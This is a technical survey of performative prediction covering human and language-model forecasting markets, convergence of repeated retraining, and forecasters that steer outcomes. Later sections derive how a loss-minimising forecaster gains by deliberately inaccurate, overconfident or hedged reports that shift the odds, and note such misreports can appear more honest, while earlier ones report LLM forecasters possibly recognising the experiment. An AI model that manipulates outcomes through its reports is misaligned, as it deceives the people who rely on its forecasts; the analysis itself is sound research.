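The table compares the experiments that paid participants for small errors. Its third and fourth columns show what would happen, apart from noise, if everyone kept forecasting 30 when p* is 60.

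| Gain b | Experiment | Miss | Share of full pay | What the markets did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | Heemeijer and colleagues | 58.57 | 0% | Settled, mostly within 10 periods |
| 0.67 | Sonnemans and Tuinstra | 10.00 | 0% | All six settled quickly |
| 0.71 | Bao and Hommes | 8.57 | 0% | All six settled, in 27 to 42 periods |
| 0.86 | Bao and Hommes | 4.29 | 63% | None of five settled |
| 0.95 | Bao and Hommes | 1.43 | 96% | None of four settled |
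| 0.95 | Heemeijer and colleagues | 1.43 | 96% | Slow swings around 60 |

Bao and Hommes suggest that a positive-feedback market settles only if its gain is about 0.7 or less, but the evidence doesn't establish the limit that precisely. None of these experiments tested a gain between 0.71 and 0.86, and Sonnemans and Tuinstra mention a guessing game that behaved much like the others at 0.9. The limit probably depends on how strongly people extrapolate, how far ahead they must forecast and how the experimenter pays them.

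People kept extrapolating in the calmer housing markets. Bao and Hommes fitted a trend rule to each participant, and among those whose coefficient was statistically significant, the median was 1.28 without builders and 1.38 at the gain of 0.71. At that gain, a coefficient of 1.38 is just low enough for the swings to die out. The weaker feedback may therefore have stabilised prices without making people much less inclined to follow trends.

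### Looking further ahead

Forecasters may also look further than one or two periods ahead. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, studies a laboratory market for an asset that pays a constant dividend. Traders plan over a fixed number of periods, and the current price depends on their forecasts of the average price over that time. The paper proves that feedback in this market is always positive but weakens as the planning horizon gets longer. When traders have different horizons, the feedback is stronger if more of them have short ones.

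Their experiment compared markets where forecasters had a horizon of one period, markets where they had a horizon of ten, and two mixtures. Prices often moved far from p* and stayed away for long stretches when all forecasters had the short horizon. When all had the long horizon, prices appeared to be converging to p*, and a modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough to stabilise a mixed market.

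A weaker gain may not be the only reason, because participants with long horizons also disagreed more with each other, which made it harder for them to settle on a common trend. Changing the horizon changes both the feedback and the difficulty of the forecasting task, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

### Language models as forecasters and traders

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the Heemeijer experiment with large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in place of people. They tested both positive and negative feedback. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods, with instructions close to those given to the human participants. The prompt also stated whether feedback was positive or negative.

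Under negative feedback, GPT-4 markets settled in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 markets in about 25, while markets of people took ten or fewer. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 markets swung widely and slowly without settling, while GPT-4 markets soon settled slightly above 60. A shared forecast of 63 would miss by only 0.14, so the models would have had almost no error to correct. Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback but mostly didn't under negative feedback.

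The results depended on how many of its own earlier answers each copy of GPT-4 could reread, though every copy saw the full price history. GPT-4 settled when each copy could reread three or five answers, but with only one it failed to settle under either positive or negative feedback.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, but only under positive feedback. They used an older asset market with a gain of 0.95, in which participants know the dividend and the interest rate and can work out that the asset's fundamental value, the price its future dividends justify, is 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

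When all six forecasters were copies of one model, the results varied widely:

- o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed a bubble every time, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40 percent of runs.
- Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near 60.
- GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, R1-Llama and R1-Qwen formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

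Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it reasoned step by step, but not when the researchers switched that reasoning off. They suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not capable enough to work out the fundamental value.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had models buy and sell an asset whose fundamental value was 14, with 20 copies of one model in each market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, while Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble with a harder crash. The price kept rising in the GPT-3.5 market, and in the Gemini 1.5 Pro market it fell well below 14 before recovering. Prices in all six markets stayed much closer to the fundamental value than in the average human market. This experiment had no fixed price formula, so its results don't correspond to a particular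 value of b.

Of these three studies, only the one by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested negative feedback, and only with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer models' steadiness at 60 is hard to interpret without a negative-feedback test for comparison. Some of them may also have recognised the experiment, since o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify it and its main result when Saxena and colleagues asked. They doubt that this explains the main findings, because no model could report how high the human bubbles had gone and none reproduced the human results exactly.

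A model that keeps forecasting 60 in a market with copies of itself may not do so alongside different models. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the models had formed bubbles among their own copies, but about half of the runs produced a bubble. They also placed a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, earned less than they could have and switched to following the trend, which is more accurate when the other five forecasts are away from 60.

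Gemini-3-Flash did this more profitably. In its written justifications, it predicted the other participants' forecasts and based its own on them. It earned an average of 536 points per period out of a possible 1,300, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies beside it and 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position. Bubbles also rose and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market than with six Qwen copies. However, anticipating other forecasters helps a model predict the price more accurately, and a trend-following forecast adds to the trend whatever the reason for it, so these results are not yet evidence of steering. To distinguish steering from prediction, an experimenter could give the model the same price history in a market where its forecast had no effect on the price, and see whether it made the same forecasts.

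## A model retrained on data it has influenced

Organisations update predictive models much as farmers update price forecasts. A lender trains a model on past loans, uses its predictions to set interest rates, and then trains a new model on the repayments and defaults that follow. Borrowers whom the old model rated as high risk paid a higher rate, which made them more likely to default. The new model therefore learns partly from defaults that the old one helped to cause.

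Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. In each round, the organisation deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and replaces the model with the one with the lowest average loss on those data. The model stops changing only when it is performatively stable.

θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying a model can change the information the next model learns from, as well as the outcomes. For example, loan applicants may close credit lines to get a better score. G(θ) stands for the parameters that best fit the data produced by deploying θ. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), so θ is stable if G(θ) = θ. The framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so people respond to the current model and not to earlier ones.

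### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Their theorem uses three constants:

- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards around the best fit. For each unit of distance from the best fit, its slope grows by at least γ.
- **Smoothness, β.** If a data point changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. The same limit applies when the parameters change by one unit.
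- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε on average. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one dataset into the other by the shortest route.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. For the squared loss (y − p)², γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be below 1.

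Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof, which compares the refits of any two models, θ and φ:

1. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so on those data the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero.
2. Now replace φ's data with θ's. The data move by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, so the slope at G(φ) is now at most εβ times that distance.
3. On θ's data, the slope is zero at G(θ) and grows by at least γ per unit of distance. The slope at G(φ) is therefore at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).
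4. Combining steps 2 and 3, the distance between G(θ) and G(φ) is at most εβ/γ times the distance between θ and φ.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together. There can't be two different stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer while leaving both unchanged. With each round of retraining, the distance between successive models also shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so the models converge to a stable one.

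Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. Suppose the loss is yθ, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, with ε positive. The stable value of θ is zero. But if θ starts slightly positive, y is positive too, and retraining sets θ to −1. The next round sets it to 1, and θ alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

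The theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence, but retraining may also converge when the condition is far from met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the credit records of 18,357 people. In the simulation, these people altered three of their ten features to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds at small values of ε and failed to converge at large ones. The theorem covered only the smallest value tried, 0.01.

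This simulation used an invented reaction from borrowers. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that most experiments in the field also add an artificial reaction to an existing dataset. Real tests are difficult because borrowers may take years to change their finances and reapply. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is practical only where new data are easy to collect, so a guarantee of convergence after ten rounds may be of little use to a lender.

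### The sign of the feedback

Suppose a model is a single forecast p, the loss is squared error, and the reaction function f is a straight line with slope b. The best fit to the resulting outcomes is their average, f(p), so full retraining makes f(p) the next forecast. This is the same updating rule as naive expectations in the cobweb market.

Perdomo and colleagues also study repeated gradient descent, in which the organisation takes one step down the slope of the loss on the latest data and then redeploys the model. At forecast p, the average slope is −2(f(p) − p), so a step of size η moves the forecast by 2η(f(p) − p). This is adaptive expectations with update weight w = 2η.

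Sensitivity in this example is the absolute value of the gain b, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for a gain of 0.9 as for −0.9. It gives no guarantee for 2 or −2, even though slower updating can make forecasts converge at −2 (but not at 2). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that gradient descent converges under the same condition as full retraining, ε below γ/β, so their result doesn't cover −2 either.

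Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, distinguishes positive from negative feedback. He assumes that the average outcome is a fixed part, called the stable signal, plus b times the deployed prediction. He finds that the limits on b for full retraining match those for naive expectations in the cobweb market, and the limits for gradient steps match those for adaptive expectations. His proof for gradient steps covers an organisation that redeploys after every data point. It requires that the data vary enough to identify each parameter and that the steps shrink gradually, much like the weights that farmers can give to new prices.

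Hardt also shows that a forecaster can find the stable, self-confirming forecast without waiting for retraining to converge. In a market where f(p) = 300 − 2p, a forecast of 110 leads to a price of 80, and a forecast of 80 leads to a price of 140. Retraining changes the forecast by −30 and then by 60. The ratio of the two changes is −2, which is the gain. The fixed part is 80 + 2 × 110, or 300, so the stable forecast is 300/(1 + 2), or 100. The method works even though the forecasts are diverging, but it requires the price to respond linearly to the forecast, in the same way each round, and enough data to average out chance.

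If b is above 1, the organisation can still make retraining converge by penalising large predictions. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the refit becomes f(p)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges if the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ. Suppose f(p) = 30 + 1.2p and δ is 0.5. The penalty stops the forecast from growing without limit, but the forecast settles at 100, a third below the resulting outcome of 150.

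Hardt argues that such a model can still rank things correctly. If a video platform predicts watch time, each video's prediction settles at the same multiple of its quality, so better videos still rank higher. This depends on every video having the same gain. Without a penalty, a video with a fixed part of 10 and no feedback settles at 10, while one with a fixed part of 8 and a gain of 0.5 settles at 16. Hardt's formula for unequal gains allows such reversals.

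Hardt applies the same analysis to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier versions. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text, the feedback is positive with a gain of λ. At λ = 0.9, the difference from real text shrinks by 10 percent per round, so it takes 44 rounds to shrink by 99 percent. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new text in the same proportions, the difference shrinks much more slowly, and halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. He assumes that each model fits its training data perfectly and that data are unlimited, so the result doesn't rule out damage from sampling errors that build up from one version to the next.

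### Two forecasts that affect each other

When a model makes several predictions, each one may affect the others' outcomes. A matrix of slopes, one for each prediction's effect on each outcome, then replaces the single slope b. Feedback can occur even if no prediction affects its own outcome.

Suppose a city publishes forecasts of burglaries and of police patrols, both measured as distances from their self-confirming values. For each unit added to the burglary forecast, the police add two units of patrols. For each unit added to the patrol forecast, burglaries fall by two units. If the burglary forecast starts one unit too high and the patrol forecast starts out correct, full retraining gives these pairs:

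(1, 0), (0, 2), (−4, 0), (0, −8), (16, 0)

The errors double every round. But if the city corrects only a fifth of each error, the pairs are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4), (0.48, 0.64) and so on. Their distance from (0, 0) shrinks by about 11 percent per round, so the predictions spiral in to the self-confirming values.

Suppose a taxi company publishes forecasts of riders and drivers. Raising the driver forecast by one unit raises the number of riders by two, and vice versa, because each group goes where it expects the other. If both forecasts start one unit too high, full retraining makes them 2, then 4, then 8 units too high. Moving each forecast only a fifth of the way to the outcome still makes them 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73 units too high. The sensitivity is 2 in both examples, so the theorem can't be used to tell them apart.

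The difference shows up in the eigenvalues of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the number by which the reaction multiplies errors of a particular pattern. In the taxi example, the eigenvalue is 2 when both forecasts are too high by the same amount, and −2 when one is too high and the other equally too low. In the burglary example, the reaction rotates every error by a quarter circle and doubles its size, so the eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers 2i and −2i, whose real parts are zero.

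Full retraining converges from every starting point only if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. For partial updates, take an eigenvalue r + si, where r is the real part. Each round multiplies the size of the corresponding error by the square root of

1 − 2w(1 − r) + w²((1 − r)² + s²).

If r is below 1, the second term reduces the error, and it outweighs the last term when w is small enough. If r is 1 or more, no positive w makes the error shrink. With several forecasts, the condition that b be below 1 therefore becomes the condition that every eigenvalue have a real part below 1. In the burglary example r is 0 and s is 2, so the error shrinks for any positive w below 0.4.

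### A cutoff with no stable forecast

Slower updating can't lead to a stable model if none exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast exceeds one half and 1 otherwise. Schools can produce a reaction like this. Suppose a district gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is one half or less, and suppose that all pupils are alike, that those who get help always graduate and that the others never do. (Real effects are smaller, though data from Wisconsin schools do show a jump at such a cutoff.)

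If the district forecasts 0, everyone gets help and everyone graduates. The retrained model forecasts 1, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the next model forecasts 0 again. The forecasts alternate forever, and each is as wrong as it could be. The reaction function jumps over the diagonal, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty, so no forecast is self-confirming.

The district could instead retrain on all the data so far. Its forecast would then be the average of all past outcomes, and starting from 0 it would run

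0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, ...

The forecasts approach one half, but the outcomes never settle. Everyone graduates in years when the forecast is exactly one half, and nobody graduates in years when it is slightly higher.

### How hard a stable model is to find

A stable model exists if the data respond continuously to the model, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters have finite bounds. If the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, the forecaster can easily find a stable one by bisection, even when retraining diverges. The forecaster first announces 0.5, then keeps the upper half of the range if the outcome is higher than the forecast and the lower half if it is lower. The forecaster then announces the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats the process. After twenty announcements, the forecaster has located a self-confirming forecast to within one part in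 a million.

This method doesn't extend easily to models with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, for reasons like those behind Brouwer's theorem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and include finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own.

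The problem is this hard even with squared loss and a linear reaction, if each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Each parameter may then be at 0, at 1 or in between, which allows about 7 × 10²³ combinations for 50 parameters. Without these bounds, anyone who knew the reaction could solve the problem as a set of linear equations.

The problem becomes hard abruptly at the threshold. Finding a model that is stable to within 0.0001 is already PPAD-hard for ratios of up to about 1.007. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that some reactions require exponentially many refits, however the organisation chooses which models to deploy.

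These worst-case results show that no known method is fast for every problem with a ratio above 1, but many individual problems may be easy. The ratio, like Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, doesn't account for the sign of the feedback. The market with b = −2 has a ratio of 2, but farmers can solve it by averaging past prices.

### Choosing a model at random

An organisation can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that organisations can find such mixtures however the data change in response to the model, even if a tiny change in the model can change the data abruptly.

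The proof uses regret, which is a forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed forecast in hindsight. A no-regret method guarantees that the average regret per round falls towards zero, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The guarantee therefore also holds when people react to forecasts. Suppose an organisation uses a no-regret method to deploy T models in turn, and then picks one of them at random for each new case. The data from the T rounds are a sample of what this mixture produces. No single model would have done much better on those data than the deployed models did, so the mixture is stable to within the average regret, apart from chance differences that average out to zero.

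In the school example, retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret method. Its loss is 1 every round, while a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.25, so its average regret never falls below 0.75. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. By Farina and Perdomo's bound, the district's mixture after 100 rounds is stable to within 0.056.

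A hundred deployments may be too many for a large platform, which might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/tolerance) for a model with d parameters. After each deployment, their method uses the slope of the loss to rule out part of the remaining range, and at the end it calculates a weight for each deployed model. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is below 1/d.

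With one parameter, the method resembles the halving search. In the school example, the district would deploy 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, reaching 0.501 at the tenth deployment. An equal mixture of 0.500 and 0.501 is then stable to within 0.0005.

Both results require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a case with a loss that curves downwards, 1 − (z − θ)², in which every mixture is at least 0.25 away from being stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real learning problems rarely meet such conditions on convexity, so the guarantees may not cover many deployed models.

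### What a pupil learns from one forecast

Stability is a property of the whole mixture, but each pupil sees and responds to only one forecast. If the district uses the mixture of 0.500 and 0.501, half the pupils receive a forecast of 0.500, get help and graduate. The other half receive 0.501, get no help and don't graduate. The district is in effect assigning help at random. Both forecasts give a pupil roughly even odds of graduating, but which one the pupil receives completely determines the result.

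Rounded to 0.5, the forecasts are well calibrated, since half the pupils graduate, but pupils with a forecast of 0.500 always graduate and pupils with 0.501 never do. The stability guarantee allows this pattern because it compares the mixture only with single models, each of which would give all these identical pupils the same forecast.

The mixture is still about as accurate as a public forecast can be here, because every forecast has a squared error of at least 0.25. But the district could help every pupil by forecasting 0, which has the largest possible error. So if the mixture is stable, the district has no reason to retrain, but its forecasts need not be useful to pupils or lead to good results.

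When feedback is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, the organisation doesn't need the lottery. It can average the models in the mixture found by the faster method and deploy that single model for everyone, because the average is itself stable.

### Stable but harmful

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. This is true only in the sense that the organisation eventually has no reason to change its model, and by then its forecasts may be extreme. Suppose a forecast of p makes the probability of an event 1.5p − 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a probability of 0.65, and each retraining raises the forecast further until both reach 1. Retraining then leaves the forecast at 1 because it is perfectly accurate, but the feedback has made the event certain.

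Retraining can also lead to a bad result when the feedback is weak enough for the original theorem to apply. Suppose a lender charges higher interest rates when it predicts higher risk, and the higher rates cause more defaults, so that a predicted risk of p leads to a default rate of f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A model trained on loans made without a surcharge predicts 0.2. After deployment, 32 percent of borrowers default, so the model seems to have underestimated the risk. The next models predict 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44, and the predictions converge to 0.5. Each update looks like a correction, but over the whole process the default rate rises from 20 percent toward 50 percent.

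The stable forecast is also the least accurate by the lender's own measure. At 0.5 the expected Brier loss is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, compared with 0.20 at a forecast of 0. With this loss, the stable forecast can be the worst once the gain exceeds one half, well before retraining stops converging. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but here that distance is 0.6, which is too large to rule out any forecast.

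The lender in this example chooses each model by its loss on existing data, without considering how the model will affect future borrowers, so it isn't steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. At 0.5 the prediction matches the default rate exactly, and more data will only confirm it. To discover that lower interest rates would lead to fewer defaults, the lender would have to try a different forecast or study how borrowers respond to the rates it charges.

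## One forecaster and a coin whose odds follow the forecast

Unlike the lender in the last example, the forecaster here steers. It knows the whole reaction function and picks the announcement with the lowest expected Brier loss, counting the announcement's own effect on the odds. If the reaction function is a straight line, simple algebra shows how far and in which direction this forecaster departs from the self-confirming prediction, and how much doing so lowers its expected loss.

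### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show that stable and optimal models differ. Each coin has a mark, X, which is 1 if the coin leans towards heads and −1 if it leans towards tails. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is then

1/2 + μX + bθX

Here μ is the coin's lean when the forecast is one half, and b is the feedback gain. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − b), but the expected loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2b). The two values are equal only if b is zero.

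Suppose μ is 0.07 and b is 0.3. The stable θ is then 0.1, so the stable forecast for a coin marked 1 is 0.6, and such coins land heads 60 percent of the time. The optimal θ is 0.175, which gives a forecast of 0.675, and the coins then land heads 62.25 percent of the time. This forecast is about five percentage points too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

### Finding the best report

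The expected Brier loss is again (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where f is short for f(p), the first term is inaccuracy and the second is uncertainty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the same split to explain why forecasters manipulate towards easier problems. A forecaster can lower its expected loss by making its forecast less accurate if that reduces uncertainty by more than it increases inaccuracy.

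Take a straight-line reaction, f(p) = p* + b(p − p*), and suppose the forecaster raises its report by a small amount h. The expected loss changes for two reasons:

- The report fits the current probability better or worse. This changes the loss by 2(p − f)h.
- The probability of the event moves by bh. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, a difference of 1 − 2p, so this changes the loss by b(1 − 2p)h.

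The first change is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and the second is steering. At the best report the two cancel out, which gives

report − truth = b(p − 1/2)

Substituting the straight line for f and solving for p gives

best report = p* + b(p* − 1/2)/(1 − 2b)

saving over honesty = b²(p* − 1/2)²/(1 − 2b)

Honesty here means announcing p*. The last two formulas hold if b is below one half and the best report lies between 0 and 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived the same best report for positive feedback, with an extra term for the cost of failing an audit. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved a general condition that implies the formula for report minus truth for either sign of b, but their two-outcome simulations cover only slopes from 0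 to 1. The results for negative b are this report's own, obtained by applying the same algebra to a falling line.

The table shows the best report when p* is 0.6. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.24 in every row.

| Gain b | Best report | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Saving over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.573 | 0.616 | 0.0019 | 0.2365 | 0.0016 |
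| −0.3 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.0006 | 0.2388 | 0.00056 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | 0.00225 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.0064 | 0.0736 | 0.16 |

Whenever b is not zero, the true probability ends up above 0.6, so the forecaster makes the event more predictable under both positive and negative feedback. The forecaster's report is overconfident (above the true probability) when feedback is positive and hedged (below it) when feedback is negative.

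### Why the sign sets the direction

A forecaster that has announced more than one half has a lower loss if the event happens. Under positive feedback, raising the forecast makes the event more likely, so the forecaster exaggerates. Under negative feedback, lowering the forecast makes the event more likely, so it hedges. If p* is below one half, the forecaster prefers that the event not happen, so it lowers its forecast under positive feedback and raises it under negative feedback. At exactly one half it has no preference, and a small misreport brings no benefit.

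This pattern doesn't require the reaction function to be a straight line. Suppose p* is above one half and the function never rises. A report above p* makes the event less likely, which hurts a forecaster who has said it is likely. A report below one half makes the event more likely, which hurts a forecaster who has said it is unlikely. Both reports are also inaccurate, so only a report between one half and p* can beat honesty. If the function never falls, reports in that range can't beat honesty, and a forecaster can gain only by reporting above p* or below one half.

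In Chan's "reversion" model, the chance of the outcome is a curved function of the forecast. A near-certain forecast that a candidate will win may lead her supporters to stay at home, so the more extreme the forecast, the closer the race. Suppose her chance of winning follows Chan's curve, falling from 0.8 after a forecast of one half to 0.5 after a forecast of certainty. The self-confirming forecast is then 0.734. Without audits, the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by forecasting 0.681, which makes her voters less complacent but understates her chance of winning, which is then 0.760.

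Under negative feedback, the incentive to steer is small if the reaction is a straight line, because the line can't fall steeply without leaving the range from 0 to 1. When p* is 0.6, for example, the gain can't be below −2/3. For any falling line, steering reduces the loss by at most about 0.0042, and the report misses the true probability by at most about 6.7 percentage points. Under positive feedback, the reduction can approach 0.25, the entire loss of an honest forecaster at p* = 0.5.

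A forecaster can gain far more by hedging when the reaction function drops steeply. Suppose a school district helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below roughly 0.75. All pupils with a forecast of 0.74 or less graduate, half of those with a forecast of 0.76 or more do, and the probability falls linearly in between. The self-confirming forecast is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 0.74 instead, the pupil is certain to graduate and the loss is only 0.0676. This benefits the pupil, but the forecast is 26 points too low.

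### When the gain exceeds one half

Under positive feedback, the best report reaches certainty before b reaches one half. With p* = 0.6 this happens at b = 0.44, and with p* = 0.9 at b = 0.17. From there on, the forecaster announces 1 and the formulas for an interior report no longer apply. Similarly, for the bank in the first section, with p* = 0.2 and a gain of 0.4, the formula gives an impossible −0.4, so the forecaster announces 0. Perdomo and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring b < 1/2 − μ, which is exactly the condition that keeps the optimal forecast for their coin below 1.

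Plotted against the report, the expected loss curves upwards when b is below 1/2, so it has a single lowest point. When b is above 1/2, it curves downwards, and the lowest loss is at one of the ends, 0 or 1. With p* = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the worst report is 0.467, with an expected loss of 0.251. The honest report, 0.6, does little better, with a loss of 0.24. Announcing 0 gives a loss of 0.12 and announcing 1 gives 0.08, so the forecaster scores better than honesty even by predicting with certainty the result that is less likely under the honest forecast.

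If p* is exactly 1/2, the honest report changes from the best report to the worst as b rises past 1/2. At b = 1/2 every report has an expected loss of 0.25, and when b is slightly higher the forecaster does best by announcing 0 or 1. This is why the lender's stable forecast of 0.5, with a gain of 0.6, was the least accurate available. For other values of p*, the honest report is not quite the worst. Negative feedback has no such turning point, because 1 − 2b is always positive and so the loss curves upwards.

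Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove a general version of this threshold, using the constants γ, β and ε from the retraining theorem. A model's loss after deployment is guaranteed to be convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. For squared loss γ equals β, so the threshold is one half, as for the coin. The theorem also requires a condition on the data produced by deploying a weighted average of two models. Any fixed model's loss on that data must be no higher than its loss on a mixture, with the same weights, of the data the two models produce. The coin meets this condition.

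They also show what can go wrong between the two limits. In their example, the outcome is ε times the parameter θ, and the loss is (γ/2)θ² minus β times θ times the outcome. Once deployed, a model therefore has a loss of

(γ/2 − εβ)θ²

The only stable model is θ = 0. If ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to it. But the expression in brackets is negative in that range, so θ = 0 has the highest loss of any model. The organisation could lower its loss by choosing another model, and the size of the reduction depends only on how large θ may be.

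Strong positive feedback can also make a misreport harder to notice, like the shared errors in the laboratory markets. In the table, the forecaster moves the probability by 8 points at b = 0.4, and the report misses the true probability by 12 points. At b = 0.8, the forecaster moves it by 32 points, but the report misses by only 8. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern in the largest possible miss at each slope, which rises until the slope is about one half and then falls. Someone who judged forecasters only by comparing their reports with results might conclude that the one with more influence was more honest.

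### Numerical outcomes with constant noise

Steering the coin pays because a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A price lacks this property if, as in the first wheat example, chance adds the same variation whatever the forecast. The expected squared error is then

(1 − b)²(p − p*)² + noise variance

The forecaster can't change the noise, and the first term is zero at p*. So unless b is exactly 1, the self-confirming forecast is the only best one, whether the feedback is positive or negative and however strong it is.

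Miller and colleagues give an example in which the average outcome is b times the forecast and the noise variance is always 1. Full retraining multiplies the forecast by b each round, so the forecast diverges if b is 2 or −2. A forecaster who knows how the outcome reacts would still announce zero, the self-confirming value. For the coin with b = 0.3, retraining converges to p*, removing 70 percent of the remaining distance each round, but a forecaster who knows the reaction would rather announce a different value.

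Constant noise removes the motive to steer only if the forecaster can describe the outcome correctly. In Miller and colleagues' regression example, deploying a model shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, but the model has no constant term to predict that shift. Suppose the model predicts θx, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is x + θ plus noise. Retraining settles at θ = 1, where predictions are too low by 1 on average. At θ = 1/2, the model gets the effect of x wrong, but the shift is half as large, and the expected squared error, excluding noise, falls from 1 to 1/2. A forecaster limited to this model therefore gains by steering outcomes toward ones the model can fit better.

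### Noise that varies

Steering can again reduce the forecaster's expected error if some outcomes are noisier than others. In the wheat market, where f(p) = 150 − 0.5p and p* is 100, suppose the variance of the price falls by 2 for each dollar that the average price rises. The best forecast is then 99.78, which raises the average price to 100.11 and lowers the expected squared error by 0.11. In a market with the same p* and the same noise but a gain of +0.5, the best forecast is 102, which raises the average price to 101 and lowers the expected squared error by 1, nine times as much.

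The difference comes from what it costs to move the outcome. To raise the average price by one dollar, the forecaster must move its forecast by 1/b dollars, and it then misses the average by (1 − b)/b dollars. The squared miss is 1 at b = 0.5 and 9 at b = −0.5. If the variance changes by s for each unit of the average outcome, the saving is

b²s²/(4(1 − b)²)

The feedback gain therefore determines how much the forecaster loses by steering. The forecaster has a reason to steer only if some outcomes are more predictable than others. Otherwise s is zero, and steering gains it nothing even when the loss would be very small. If s changes with the outcome, the formula is only approximate.

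The coin's threshold of one half has the same explanation. Its variance is f(1 − f), which falls faster and faster as the probability moves away from one half. This curvature reduces the coefficient of the misreporting penalty from (1 − b)² to (1 − b)² − b², which equals 1 − 2b. Misreporting therefore starts to benefit the forecaster when b reaches one half, whereas for a numerical outcome with constant noise the penalty doesn't disappear until b reaches 1.

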